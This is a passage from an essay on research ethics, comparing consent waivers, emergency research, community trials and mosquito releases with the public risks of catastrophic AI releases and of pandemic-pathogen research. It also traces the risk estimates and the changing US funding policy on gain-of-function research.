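The volunteers in the Imperial trial agreed to let researchers infect them. Other studies involve people who cannot consent, because they are unconscious or because the researchers are changing something that a whole town shares. Regulators and ethics bodies allow some of these studies, but they require something in place of consent and usually allow very little risk.

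### Waivers for minimal-risk studies

The Common Rule allows a general waiver of consent only if the study poses minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) also requires that a study using identifiable information be impracticable with anonymous information, and that researchers tell subjects more about the study afterwards whenever appropriate.

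A study of whether old hospital records predict strokes could easily qualify for a waiver of consent, because the researchers could not trace 50,000 former patients and the main risk is a data leak. But a board cannot waive consent for a dangerous study just because it needs a million people. The FDA adopted matching criteria for minimal-risk trials of drugs and devices in *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023).

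The waiver is mainly for people whom researchers have not asked for consent. If someone has refused broad consent for researchers to store her samples and use them in later studies, a board cannot waive her consent to that use.

Another waiver in the same section has no minimal-risk limit, though the risks must still be reasonable. It covers studies of public benefit or service programs that state or local officials run or approve. Beyond that, the board only has to find that the study could not practicably be done with consent. Georgia's fees for Medicaid patients were this kind of project. In effect, the approval of accountable officials replaces each person's consent.

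### Emergency research and the PolyHeme trial

A patient bleeding to death in an ambulance cannot give informed consent, and an experimental treatment for her condition poses far more than minimal risk. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996) created what the agency calls a "narrow exception" to the consent requirement for such cases.

eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets the conditions for enrolling patients in a trial without their consent. The subjects must be in a life-threatening situation for which the available treatments are "unproven or unsatisfactory". They must be unable to consent because of their medical condition, and the treatment must begin before researchers can reach anyone with legal authority to consent for them. There must also be no reasonable way to identify future subjects in advance. The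 trial must offer subjects a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal studies and other evidence. Its risks must be reasonable given the patients' condition and what doctors know about the standard treatment and the new one.

Before the trial, the researchers must also publish its risks and expected benefits and consult representatives of the communities where it will take place. The communities do not vote on the trial, and *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, a review of patient and public views, notes that regulators never clearly defined the purpose of the consultation. An independent committee must monitor the data. If the researchers cannot reach a patient's legal representative in time, they must try to find a relative and ask whether he or she objects.

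Northfield Laboratories used the exception to test PolyHeme, a blood substitute that carries oxygen. Ambulance crews gave badly bleeding patients either PolyHeme or saline, which replaces lost fluid but carries no oxygen. Few people objected to this comparison, since the ambulances had no blood to give. The median journey to the hospital took 26 minutes. Blood was available there, but doctors kept giving patients in the PolyHeme group PolyHeme instead for up to 12 hours, even if nobody had obtained consent.

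In an open letter to review boards in 2006, Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued that the exception to consent should have ended as soon as blood was available. They supported emergency research without consent and accepted that nobody knew whether PolyHeme or blood was better. They thought that uncertainty justified a trial with consenting patients, but did not make blood an unsatisfactory treatment. They also suspected that the 12 hours were meant to imitate a battlefield, where evacuation can take that long. If so, injured civilians bore an extra risk for the benefit of soldiers.

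The FDA's guidance was more favorable to the company. Stonecipher (2007) reports in *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research* that, under a 1998 information sheet, an existing treatment counted as unproven or unsatisfactory whenever clinical equipoise existed. He thought the trial might satisfy this guidance but not a reasonable reading of the regulation, and he seems right. Equipoise helps a board decide whether it is fair to offer patients either treatment, and patients can ordinarily still refuse. If equipoise also allows researchers to enroll patients without consent, the exception covers almost any emergency trial in which patients are too ill to answer.

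By March 2006, review boards in 18 states had approved the trial and an unknown number had rejected it, according to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley to the FDA. A board that rejects such a trial must explain why in writing, and the sponsor must pass the explanation to the FDA and to other boards reviewing the trial. Kipnis, King and Nelson could not confirm that this had happened.

Each hospital held information sessions and told residents they could opt out by notifying the study site, according to Duke Health's *Results of Blood Substitute Trial Show No Survival Advantage to Trauma Patients*. This protected only people who heard about the trial before they were injured. About 13% of the 350 patients assigned to PolyHeme died, compared with 10% of the 364 who received standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out several extra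 deaths per 100 patients.

### Trials that randomize whole communities

In a cluster randomized trial, researchers assign whole groups, such as villages or hospital wards, to one treatment or another. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* (Singh, 2019) describes a malaria trial in rural Pakistan. Researchers divided the area into nine sectors of about 2,000 people each. They sprayed living quarters, storage rooms and animal quarters with an insecticide in some sectors but not others. They thought it infeasible to ask every resident for consent, and a resident who refused could hardly have avoided the insecticide. The village elders gave permission instead.

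Singh thinks permission from someone who speaks for a group may be an acceptable substitute for individual consent. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) rejects that idea. It calls such a person a gatekeeper and holds that gatekeepers should not consent on behalf of the group's members. Proxy consent is usually for people who cannot decide for themselves, and it should come from someone who knows their values well. An elder who consents for 2,000 competent adults is deciding for people who can decide for themselves, and cannot know all of their values well.

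Under the Ottawa Statement, a committee could still waive consent for the Pakistani trial if the trial was infeasible without the waiver and posed no more than minimal risk. The residents' main protection would then be the limit on risk, not the elders' approval. International guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences also require the research to have important social value.

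Gatekeepers can protect the interests of a group as a whole. If a trial may substantially affect those interests, researchers should seek permission from someone with legitimate authority over the decision. The authority must come with that person's office, and the group's members must recognize it. A school principal may decide whether the school takes part, but teachers who are research subjects must still consent for themselves unless a committee waives the requirement. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* also calls for a narrower view of gatekeepers' authority.

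Researchers do not always follow such guidance. *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials* surveyed trials published between 2014 and 2019 that tested treatments under everyday conditions. Researchers obtained consent in 85% of them and reported a waiver or no consent in 7%. Any reasons they gave for not obtaining consent fell short of the minimum criteria in international guidance.

### Releasing mosquitoes

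To reduce dengue and similar diseases, researchers have released mosquitoes that are genetically modified or that carry Wolbachia, a bacterium that cannot infect people but makes mosquitoes less able to transmit viruses. These mosquitoes fly into the homes of people who did not agree to their release.

The World Health Organization published guidance on testing modified mosquitoes in 2014 and a second edition, *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes*, in 2021. Singh reports that the 2014 version distinguishes individual consent, community authorization and government permission. People who give blood samples must consent individually. A household that lets researchers collect mosquitoes in its home must normally consent too, though one member can answer for it. People who only live near a release do not have to give individual consent, because the researchers do not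 intervene on them "directly or deliberately". Community authorization gives everyone in the trial area some way to agree or withhold agreement.

The exclusion of neighbors is debatable. The Ottawa Statement counts people as participants if researchers directly target them by changing their environment. Releasing insects to change which mosquitoes bite a neighborhood's residents looks a lot like that, especially if the researchers want to know whether those residents get less dengue.

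Before the first Wolbachia releases in Cairns, Australia, researchers spent two years on surveys, interviews and meetings, according to *Factors influencing community engagement approaches used in Aedes aegypti management in Cairns*. The residents' answers helped persuade the researchers to ask every household for written consent. Singh reports that 97% agreed. If a household refused, the researchers did not release mosquitoes on the adjacent properties either. Residents appreciated this, but the team's commitment not to force the technology on the community was still sometimes in tension with the wishes of people who refused.

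In Vinh Luong, Vietnam, all 370 households that researchers sampled consented. *Environmental factors influence the local establishment of Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* also reports that 828 household representatives attended community meetings and approved unanimously. The local authority reviewed these results before giving written approval. The unanimity may mean that the researchers had answered people's concerns, or that people found it hard to refuse in front of their neighbors.

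Researchers running a randomized trial of Wolbachia-infected mosquitoes in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, obtained the support of the leaders of 37 urban villages. Clinic patients who joined the study gave written consent, according to *Efficacy of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments for the control of dengue*. Singh reports that researchers in the city also asked residents before putting containers of mosquitoes on their property, but released mosquitoes in public areas near homes without those households' consent. An independent assessment in 2016 had already found a negligible risk of harm over the next 30 years, according to *Reduced dengue incidence following deployments of Wolbachia-infected Aedes aegypti in Yogyakarta, Indonesia*.

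Florida Keys residents voted in November 2016 on whether they favored a trial release of genetically modified mosquitoes in the small community of Key Haven, according to ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016). Key Haven voted against it by 419 to 224, but Monroe County, which includes Key Haven, voted in favor by 23,218 to 16,912. Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test* reports that the vote was not binding and the mosquito district's commissioners would decide.

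The result depended on whose votes counted. Most voters in the county would have shared any benefit from a successful trial without having the mosquitoes released around their homes. The company that developed the mosquitoes later released a newer strain elsewhere in the Keys in 2021.

| Route | Risk allowed | Demanded in place of each person's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule general waiver | Minimal | The study is impracticable without the waiver; subjects' rights and welfare are unharmed; subjects get information afterwards where appropriate |
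| Common Rule waiver for public programs | No fixed limit, but risks must be reasonable | State or local officials run or approve the study; it is impracticable without the waiver |
| US emergency exception | Possibly high, but reasonable given the patient's condition and the alternatives | Patients are incapable of consenting and may benefit directly; community consultation; public disclosure; independent monitoring |
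| Waiver under the Ottawa Statement | Minimal | The trial is infeasible without the waiver; a legitimate gatekeeper permits it if it may substantially affect the group |
| Community authorization of mosquito releases | Set case by case; officials judged it negligible in Yogyakarta | Agreement by the community and permission from government |

### A catastrophic AI risk under each route

Suppose a company wants to release a model that it thinks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing many millions of people. Most of the victims would never have used it. They are not research subjects under the Common Rule, so no board would have to decide whether to waive their consent. But one can still ask whether the release would pass review if the rules covered them.

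The company could easily show that asking everyone for consent is impracticable, as the general waiver requires, but it would fail the conditions on minimal risk and on the subjects' welfare. If the catastrophe happened, there might also be no surviving subjects to inform afterwards.

The result is less clear when the probability is much smaller. Accidents kill more than 500 Americans a day, or more than one in a million. A release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would therefore add less to each American's risk of death than a single day's accidents do. A board that considered each person separately might call that risk minimal. Yet the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that such a release would kill 8,000 people on average. He hesitates to condemn it on that calculation alone, because philosophers still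 dispute how to treat tiny chances of enormous harm. Minimal risk is a sensible limit when subjects' injuries are largely independent, but it doesn't let a board count the extra loss if everyone dies together.

The waiver for public programs would not cover a commercial release, whatever the risk. A city could use it to test a chatbot that advises people on their welfare claims, if the risks were reasonable.

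The emergency exception would not cover the release, though someone who wants faster AI development might appeal to it because millions of people are dying of diseases that AI could help to cure. Existing treatments are unsatisfactory for some of those patients, but the release would also endanger healthy people, who are not in a life-threatening situation. The exception also requires that people be unable to consent, and members of the public are conscious and can answer a question, even if asking all of them is difficult. The company might meet the condition on direct benefit for some patients if it had good evidence that this particular model would help them. It could also consult communities, publish the risks and appoint an independent monitoring committee, but it could not let a person who objected avoid the risk.

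Under the Ottawa Statement, the release would again fail the minimal-risk requirement, and it would also lack a gatekeeper. A national legislature arguably has the authority to give permission for its own country, but an AI company's chief executive does not, and no office carries recognized authority to accept such a risk for the world.

Community authorization fits best, because it does not depend on everyone's agreement. A company could seek it for a limited preview in one country if any harm would stay there. But a catastrophe would spread to other countries, and the disagreement between Key Haven and Monroe County would recur on a much larger scale. Americans might approve a release that was just as dangerous to Nigerians, who would probably get less of the benefit. A regulator would also have to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death, a far greater risk than the negligible one in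 Yogyakarta.

### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

In 2006, Sven Ove Hansson argued that informed consent does not suit risks of this kind. If a railway or a power station needed the consent of everyone it affected, one resident could veto it, however much others would gain. Anything less than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted by Häggström), and Hansson thinks it should not then be called "informed consent".

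Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, traces the problem to a difference between medicine and technology. A patient who refuses to join a trial usually avoids its risks, and the trial can continue without her. But someone who lives near a nuclear plant can avoid the risk of a meltdown only by moving away or having the plant shut down for everyone.

Hansson shows that unanimous consent cannot be necessary for every shared risk, because otherwise almost nobody could build a road. This does not mean that the builder may decide alone. There are many arrangements between giving everyone a veto and letting the company decide, including the ones that researchers used in Cairns and Yogyakarta.

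Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed one such arrangement in *Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook first published in 1983. When engineers cannot readily identify the people at risk, they would accept consent from a proxy group that represents many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk. Martin and Schinzinger would also require the information a rational person would need to be widely available in an understandable form.

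Van de Poel finds it unclear whether the proxy group has to be unanimous. If so, each member has the veto that Hansson objected to. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent. He adds that the necessary information may not exist for a new technology. The Ottawa Statement's objection to gatekeepers also applies, since the group would be answering for competent adults without knowing their values. A panel of people who share the danger might still make a better decision than a company that expects to profit, but its permission on the public's behalf would not be the public's informed consent. Van de Poel instead starts from the broader principle of respect for autonomy, and his framework includes approval by democratically legitimate bodies as one of its sixteen conditions.

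Häggström similarly thinks that individual informed consent is the wrong standard for AI, but that AI companies need collective consent, which means approval by a legitimate body on behalf of a population. In his view, they need it even if no catastrophe occurs, because their plans would disrupt the labor market and transform society. Getting it would take democratic elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood that risk. When he wrote in August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

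This is a much higher standard than societies applied to electricity or the internet, which spread without a public vote. Häggström's best reply would be that neither threatened to kill everyone. That supports a vote on catastrophic risk, but not on lost jobs, which new technologies have often caused without prior public approval. A majority can also approve something unreasonable. Review boards weigh a study's risks even when every subject has consented, and a public vote would not justify skipping that step for AI.

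Yampolskiy's 2013 argument against this research did not rely on consent, but he has since argued that nobody could consent to it. In a podcast interview that the blogger shanzson transcribed in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, he said that human subjects must comprehend what they are consenting to. If AI systems are unexplainable and unpredictable, he argued, subjects cannot comprehend them, so "this experiment can never be run ethically".

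Taken literally, this argument would also rule out many first trials of new drugs, whose effects nobody fully understands. The Common Rule requires consent forms to warn subjects, when appropriate, about risks that are "currently unforeseeable". A volunteer can understand that she is accepting an unknown risk, and she has some idea of its limits because researchers have tested the drug on animals and she can leave the trial. People exposed to a much more capable AI system might have neither safeguard, so the argument is stronger against superintelligence than against an ordinary new model.

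Yampolskiy made a better point in the same interview. The host, Steven Bartlett, said he would not drink a liquid with a 1% chance of killing him, even for a billion dollars. Yampolskiy replied that with AI everyone would die, so the choice would not be the drinker's to make. His point does not depend on whether people understand the technology, because even someone who understood it perfectly could accept the risk only for herself.

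### Whether using AI counts as consent

Some people argue that the public has already consented by using AI products in enormous numbers. Sigal Samuel discussed this argument in a 2024 Vox article about whether companies should get the public's permission before building artificial general intelligence. Facebook's researchers had relied on a similar idea when they treated agreement to a data policy as consent to their experiment.

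The argument has some force for risks that users know about and can avoid. Someone who reads that a chatbot makes mistakes and then asks it for a recipe has accepted the risk that the recipe will be bad. But she has not agreed to the development of a more powerful model, any more than a person who buys aspirin has agreed to join the manufacturer's next drug trial. The Common Rule also requires the consent process to begin with a concise presentation of key information, and terms of service rarely begin that way.

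People cannot avoid a catastrophe by not using AI. Mollen includes the right to withdraw among the protections that researchers often cannot uphold in real-world tests without severely altering the tests. A user can end some of the risks to her by closing her account, but someone who has never had an account has no similar step to take and is in as much danger from a catastrophe as the heaviest user.

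### Polls and public buy-in

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, demands a form of collective consent. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not define buy-in or name a body that would decide whether it exists.

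The institute also published a poll of 2,000 US adults, in which 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI under those conditions, so it does not show majority support for a permanent ban. The institute campaigns on the issue, which is a reason to compare its results with other polls.

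In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. The question is neutral, but it does not mention catastrophe or any policy. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 US adults that spring, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Someone worried only about the security of their bank details could choose the first answer.

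These polls are fairly good evidence that Americans have not tacitly agreed to whatever the companies build. When asked directly, most say they want more caution. The Common Rule does not let a board waive consent to the reuse of a person's samples after that person has refused it. By analogy, a company cannot easily presume the consent of people who have said they want it to wait.

Even a poll with the opposite result would not authorize a release. Respondents answer within minutes, often without any estimate of the risk, and choose from options the pollster has written. Nor do respondents have the authority to accept a danger for anyone else. In Vinh Luong, the surveys and meetings informed a decision by the local authority, which could have refused. A government could use polls about AI in the same way, but it would still have to make the decision and take responsibility for it. It would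 also need more than these three polls, which included nobody outside the United States.

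## Applying the requirement to research that could start a pandemic

Some laboratory research on viruses exposes people to a risk they never agreed to and can't opt out of. If a new influenza virus escaped and spread, it could kill people in every country. The Common Rule does not protect these people, because most of the experiments have no human subjects. But since 2011, scientists and the US government have tried to judge such experiments by the tests that research ethics applies to risky studies on people.

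### The influenza studies and the funding pause

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely passes from one person to another, but by the early 2010s it had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The teams wanted to find genetic changes that health officials could look for in wild viruses as a warning of a human pandemic.

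When the teams tried to publish, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises NIH, asked for a delay. The board feared the details would help someone make a biological weapon, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on similar experiments, but the pause lasted more than eight months. Both papers appeared that year, after the board reviewed revised drafts that defended the research's benefits to public health.

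Attention then moved from weapons to accidents. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for projects that it expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS, more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, counted 18 affected projects among the more than 250 that NIH was funding on these viruses.

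This work is usually called gain-of-function research, but that name also covers many harmless experiments, so critics often speak of potential pandemic pathogens. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) defines these as infectious agents that probably spread efficiently among people, cause serious disease, face no existing immunity in the population, and differ genetically from circulating pathogens.

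### Necessity and proportion

The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani took two tests from the Nuremberg Code. The necessity test, from the code's second point, permits an experiment only if no other method could bring society the same results. The proportion test, from the sixth point, limits the risk to what the importance of the problem warrants. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that both tests apply even more strongly to research that endangers the public. That is plausible because a volunteer has agreed to the risk and can leave the study.

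The Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report were meant for research with human subjects, and the flu researchers had experimented on ferrets. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015) addressed this problem in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*. According to Selgelid's summary in *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), they accepted that the two documents had this scope, but held that the ethical reasons behind the two tests cover risky research in general.

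They seem right about these two tests. It is wrong to endanger people for a purpose that a safer method would serve, whether or not they are research subjects. But the code's first point requires voluntary consent, and extending that requirement to the public would give everyone in the world the veto that Hansson objected to. Lipsitch and Galvani partly address this problem by calling for international agreement on acceptable risks, which would be a form of collective consent.

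The necessity test can be more or less strict, depending on what the safer method has to achieve. HHS rules for experiments on two bird flu viruses already allowed funding only if no feasible, less risky method could answer the same scientific question. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted to ask instead whether a safer method could bring the same benefit to public health. Perhaps only a ferret experiment can show what would let a particular virus spread between ferrets, but researchers who want to save lives in the next flu pandemic could instead work on vaccines against all flu strains, or on making vaccines faster.

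Lipsitch and Galvani also doubted that the experiments would help much with the warnings they were meant to provide. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of dangerous bird flu, affecting over 5 million birds. Over the same period, the main US database received only about 1,400 H5N1 sequences from birds, and most were more than eight months old when they became public. A list of worrying genetic changes helps little if nobody detects the virus until it has spread. The same change can also have different effects in different strains.

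Defenders of the experiments replied that the only way to prove such a virus is possible is to make one. Experts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, also reported using the findings, for example when deciding to send teams to Cambodia. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody knew whether the findings had improved these decisions, because nobody knew whether the strains the CDC had flagged were more dangerous than others. This is a fair reply to the claim that the research had saved lives, but it does not show that the research was useless.

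Lipsitch and Inglesby also objected to comparing the experiments with doing nothing. The money would otherwise pay for safer research, which might bring unexpected benefits too. A funder should therefore weigh only the extra benefit from including the dangerous experiments against the extra risk. The net risks test similarly compares a study drug with the best treatment available.

### Two estimates of the same risk

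Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk by multiplying the chance that an accident infects a laboratory worker by the chance that the infection then spreads around the world, and by the number of people a pandemic would kill.

Lipsitch and Inglesby took their accident rate from reports by US laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens between 2004 and 2010. Workers at the second-highest of four safety levels caught four infections. Laboratories at all levels worked a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate at the second-highest level was at least 0.2% per laboratory-year. Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would spread widely. Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was about 7 billion at the time of the estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that 1% of infected people would die from a much weakened virus, and 60% from one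 as deadly as H5N1 had been in the cases known by then.

At the low end, 0.2% times 5% gives one pandemic per 10,000 laboratory-years. That pandemic would infect 24% of 7 billion people and kill 1% of those infected, or about 17 million. Dividing 17 million by 10,000 gives 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year. The same calculation at the high end gives about 1.9 million. Lipsitch and Inglesby published a range of 2,000 to 1.4 million, partly because they rounded. They also put deaths in the mildest pandemic at only 2 million, which does not fit their inputs.

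An expected number of deaths is an average. At the low end, 9,999 of every 10,000 laboratory-years would pass without a pandemic, but a pandemic in the remaining one would kill 17 million people. The chance of a pandemic also builds up over time. Lipsitch and Galvani calculated that ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. If 10% of such infections spread widely, the whole program would have about a 2% chance of starting a pandemic.

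Fouchier, whose laboratory had done one of the disputed studies, thought these figures far too high. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015), he started with the same accident reports but pointed out that none of the reported infections involved a virus. He therefore assumed fewer than one viral infection per 70,000 person-years. He then reduced the chance of an infection three times:

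1. By a factor of 10, because his staff worked with airtight cabinets and had special training.
2. By 65%, because they were vaccinated against H5N1.
3. By another 80%, because they would receive antiviral drugs after any exposure.

With ten people in the laboratory, this gave an estimate of less than one infection in a million years. Fouchier also lowered his estimate of the chance that an infection would spread. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone who might have been exposed, and by 2 because the virus spread less easily than ordinary pandemic flu.

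| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier, for his own laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory infections | At least 1 in 500 laboratory-years | Fewer than 1 in a million laboratory-years |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | Less than 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Infections that spread | 1 in about 800 to 10,000 laboratory-years | Fewer than 1 in 33 billion laboratory-years |
| Deaths if a pandemic follows | About 17 million to 1.6 billion | Fewer, but no figure |

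The two estimates of the chance of an infection that spreads differ by a factor of about 40 million: 2,000 from the chance of infection multiplied by 20,000 from the chance of spread. Measurements support only some of the reductions behind this difference. Fouchier based the effects of the vaccine and the drugs on published studies, but he wrote that nobody knew how much the cabinets and training helped and that he assumed a reduction by a factor of at least 10.

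Lipsitch and Inglesby called that factor arbitrary in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015). They also argued that vaccination and treatment would cut the amount of virus a worker passed on by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100, and only if someone noticed the exposure in time. The accident reports came from laboratories that already routinely vaccinated and treated workers against many of the pathogens, so Fouchier was counting part of that protection twice. The lack of observed viral infections did not justify his starting rate either, because if an event has not happened in 2,044 years of observation, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,044.

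Their strongest objection is that one mistake can defeat several safeguards together. In three recent incidents at the CDC, staff had sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless, so the recipients had no reason to take precautions. A worker who doesn't know she is infected won't take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine can reduce the risk of spread by at most a factor of 10, however well it works for the other nine.

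Fouchier's final figure is also too small to trust. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is wrong about the safeguards and that the lowest estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby is right, that alone would put the risk at 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year, more than 3,000 times his figure. At 17 million deaths per pandemic, that risk amounts to nearly two expected deaths per laboratory-year.

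Fouchier's objection to using average accident rates was stronger. A laboratory with better equipment than most is probably safer, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should take this into account. They had also listed reasons why their own estimate might be too high, including that a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. Fouchier added that researchers had studied flu transmission for a decade without a recorded infection, and that natural flu pandemics come about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature. But a review board counts the risk that research adds to the natural one. The natural risk makes useful pandemic research more valuable without making a laboratory escape less harmful.

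The two sides also disagreed about how well results in ferrets predict what would happen in people. Fouchier thought that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people and kill fewer of them. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the experiments were supposed to help predict human pandemics. If ferrets are a poor guide to people, the virus is less dangerous, but the experiments are also less useful for predicting pandemics. Fouchier could still argue that the work adds to basic biology, though that is a smaller benefit than preventing a pandemic. A reviewer has to use the same assumption about ferrets to estimate both the risks and the benefits.

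### The 2016 assessment

Fouchier earned his living from this research, and his critics had campaigned for the pause, so the government needed an estimate from someone else. NIH commissioned one from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which published it in 2016. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the chance of an accident in this research in the United States causing a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% per year, or once in 50,000 to once in 1,000 years. Gryphon thought the risk from deliberate misuse was about as serious.

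These figures cover the whole country. If ten laboratories did such work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's method would give a 0.1% to 1.2% chance a year, so Gryphon's estimate was mostly lower than theirs. It was still far higher than Fouchier's, which would be less than once in 3 billion years for ten laboratories like his.

Gryphon described the benefits in words rather than putting a comparable number on them, and asked which goals only gain-of-function research could serve. Evans counted the answers in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (Evans, 2018). The research was uniquely useful for 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals for influenza, and for 3 of 13 for coronaviruses. The count weakens the claim that these experiments are generally irreplaceable, but suggests that safer methods could not replace all of them. It does not measure how much each goal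 matters, and one of the nine influenza goals might be worth more than the other fifteen combined.

Benefits are harder to quantify than risks. Analysts can count laboratory infections, but they have no similar record for benefits. A finding about a flu virus saves lives only if other scientists build on it, a company makes a better vaccine, and governments use the vaccine in time. Nobody can say how likely this is, or how much credit one experiment would deserve.

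A reviewer can still work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the risk. Gryphon estimated that an ordinary flu virus that escaped from a laboratory could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. If a pandemic from gain-of-function research killed as many, the United States' share of the research would be expected to cause between 80 and 80,000 deaths a year. A modest improvement in vaccines could justify the research at the low end of that range, but at the high end its defenders would need much better evidence than they had. The assessment therefore did not settle the argument, though it ruled out the view that the risk was negligible.

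### The 2017 criteria

The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and HHS ended the funding pause that December when it adopted a matching framework. A project that would create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen had to meet eight criteria. Independent experts had to find the science sound, and the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic. The laboratory had to be able to work safely and respond to accidents. The project also had to be ethically justifiable, judged partly by principles such as justice and respect for persons.

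The framework included the proportion and necessity tests that Lipsitch and Galvani had taken from the Nuremberg Code. The potential benefits to society had to justify the potential risks, and there had to be "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" at lower risk.

Evans argued that the necessity test, as worded, would exclude hardly anything. In the life sciences, changing the method usually changes the question slightly, so a safer experiment rarely answers exactly the same one. He wanted funders to also consider experiments that answer different questions but serve the same ends. The proportion test cannot make this comparison. Suppose a dangerous experiment would, on average, save 1,000 lives and kill 100 people, while a harmless one would save 950 lives. The dangerous experiment easily passes the proportion test, although the harmless one saves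 50 more lives on balance.

Scientists might object that funders would then be choosing their questions for them. Evans replied that funders already do this in part by prioritizing certain goals, and that research ethics already limits scientific freedom to protect other people. He accepted that some work has no good substitute. After the 2014 pause began, the government let some MERS studies continue because they aimed to create an animal in which researchers could study the disease. Evans's broader test is better for a risk that everyone shares, but it is harder for reviewers to apply, because they would have to compare distant benefits that even Gryphon could not quantify.

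By 2022, HHS had reviewed only three projects under the framework. The framework covered only pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent, and HHS reviewed a proposal only if the funding agency first decided that it might create one. The small number could mean that scientists were proposing little dangerous work, or that agencies were failing to refer it.

### From case-by-case review to a ban

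In 2024 the government issued a broader policy to replace these rules and combine them with older rules on research that others could misuse. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices the agency issued in May and June 2025 to carry out the order.

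The new policy, which the United States Government (2026) issued on July 20, bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more contagious, weakening the protection that vaccines provide, and recreating an extinct pathogen. If a project only might produce such an outcome, a new independent body must first review it and advise the funding agency on whether the ban applies.

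The policy largely replaces the weighing of individual projects with a judgment about a whole category. The government reasons that in some clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks, so nobody anywhere should do the research. A ban of this kind does not depend on researchers' optimism about their own safeguards, but it can also stop an experiment whose benefits far outweigh its risks. In a footnote, the government tells reviewers to weigh a possible contribution to vaccines or treatments against the harm to society, so it is unclear how absolute the ban is.

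The necessity test is gone, so researchers no longer have to show that no safer method exists, and a banned project stays banned even if it is the only way to learn something important. The policy does ask institutions to assess risks and benefits and to change experiments to avoid the banned outcomes. That will sometimes lead them to a safer method, but they do not have to look for one with the same public health benefit.

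The policy has had a mixed reception. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want stricter rules worry about its vague wording. Lipsitch, one of these scientists, says in a September 2026 article on the Chinese site Huxiu that the policy could prove too lenient or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so these projects are unlike the experiments that started the dispute.

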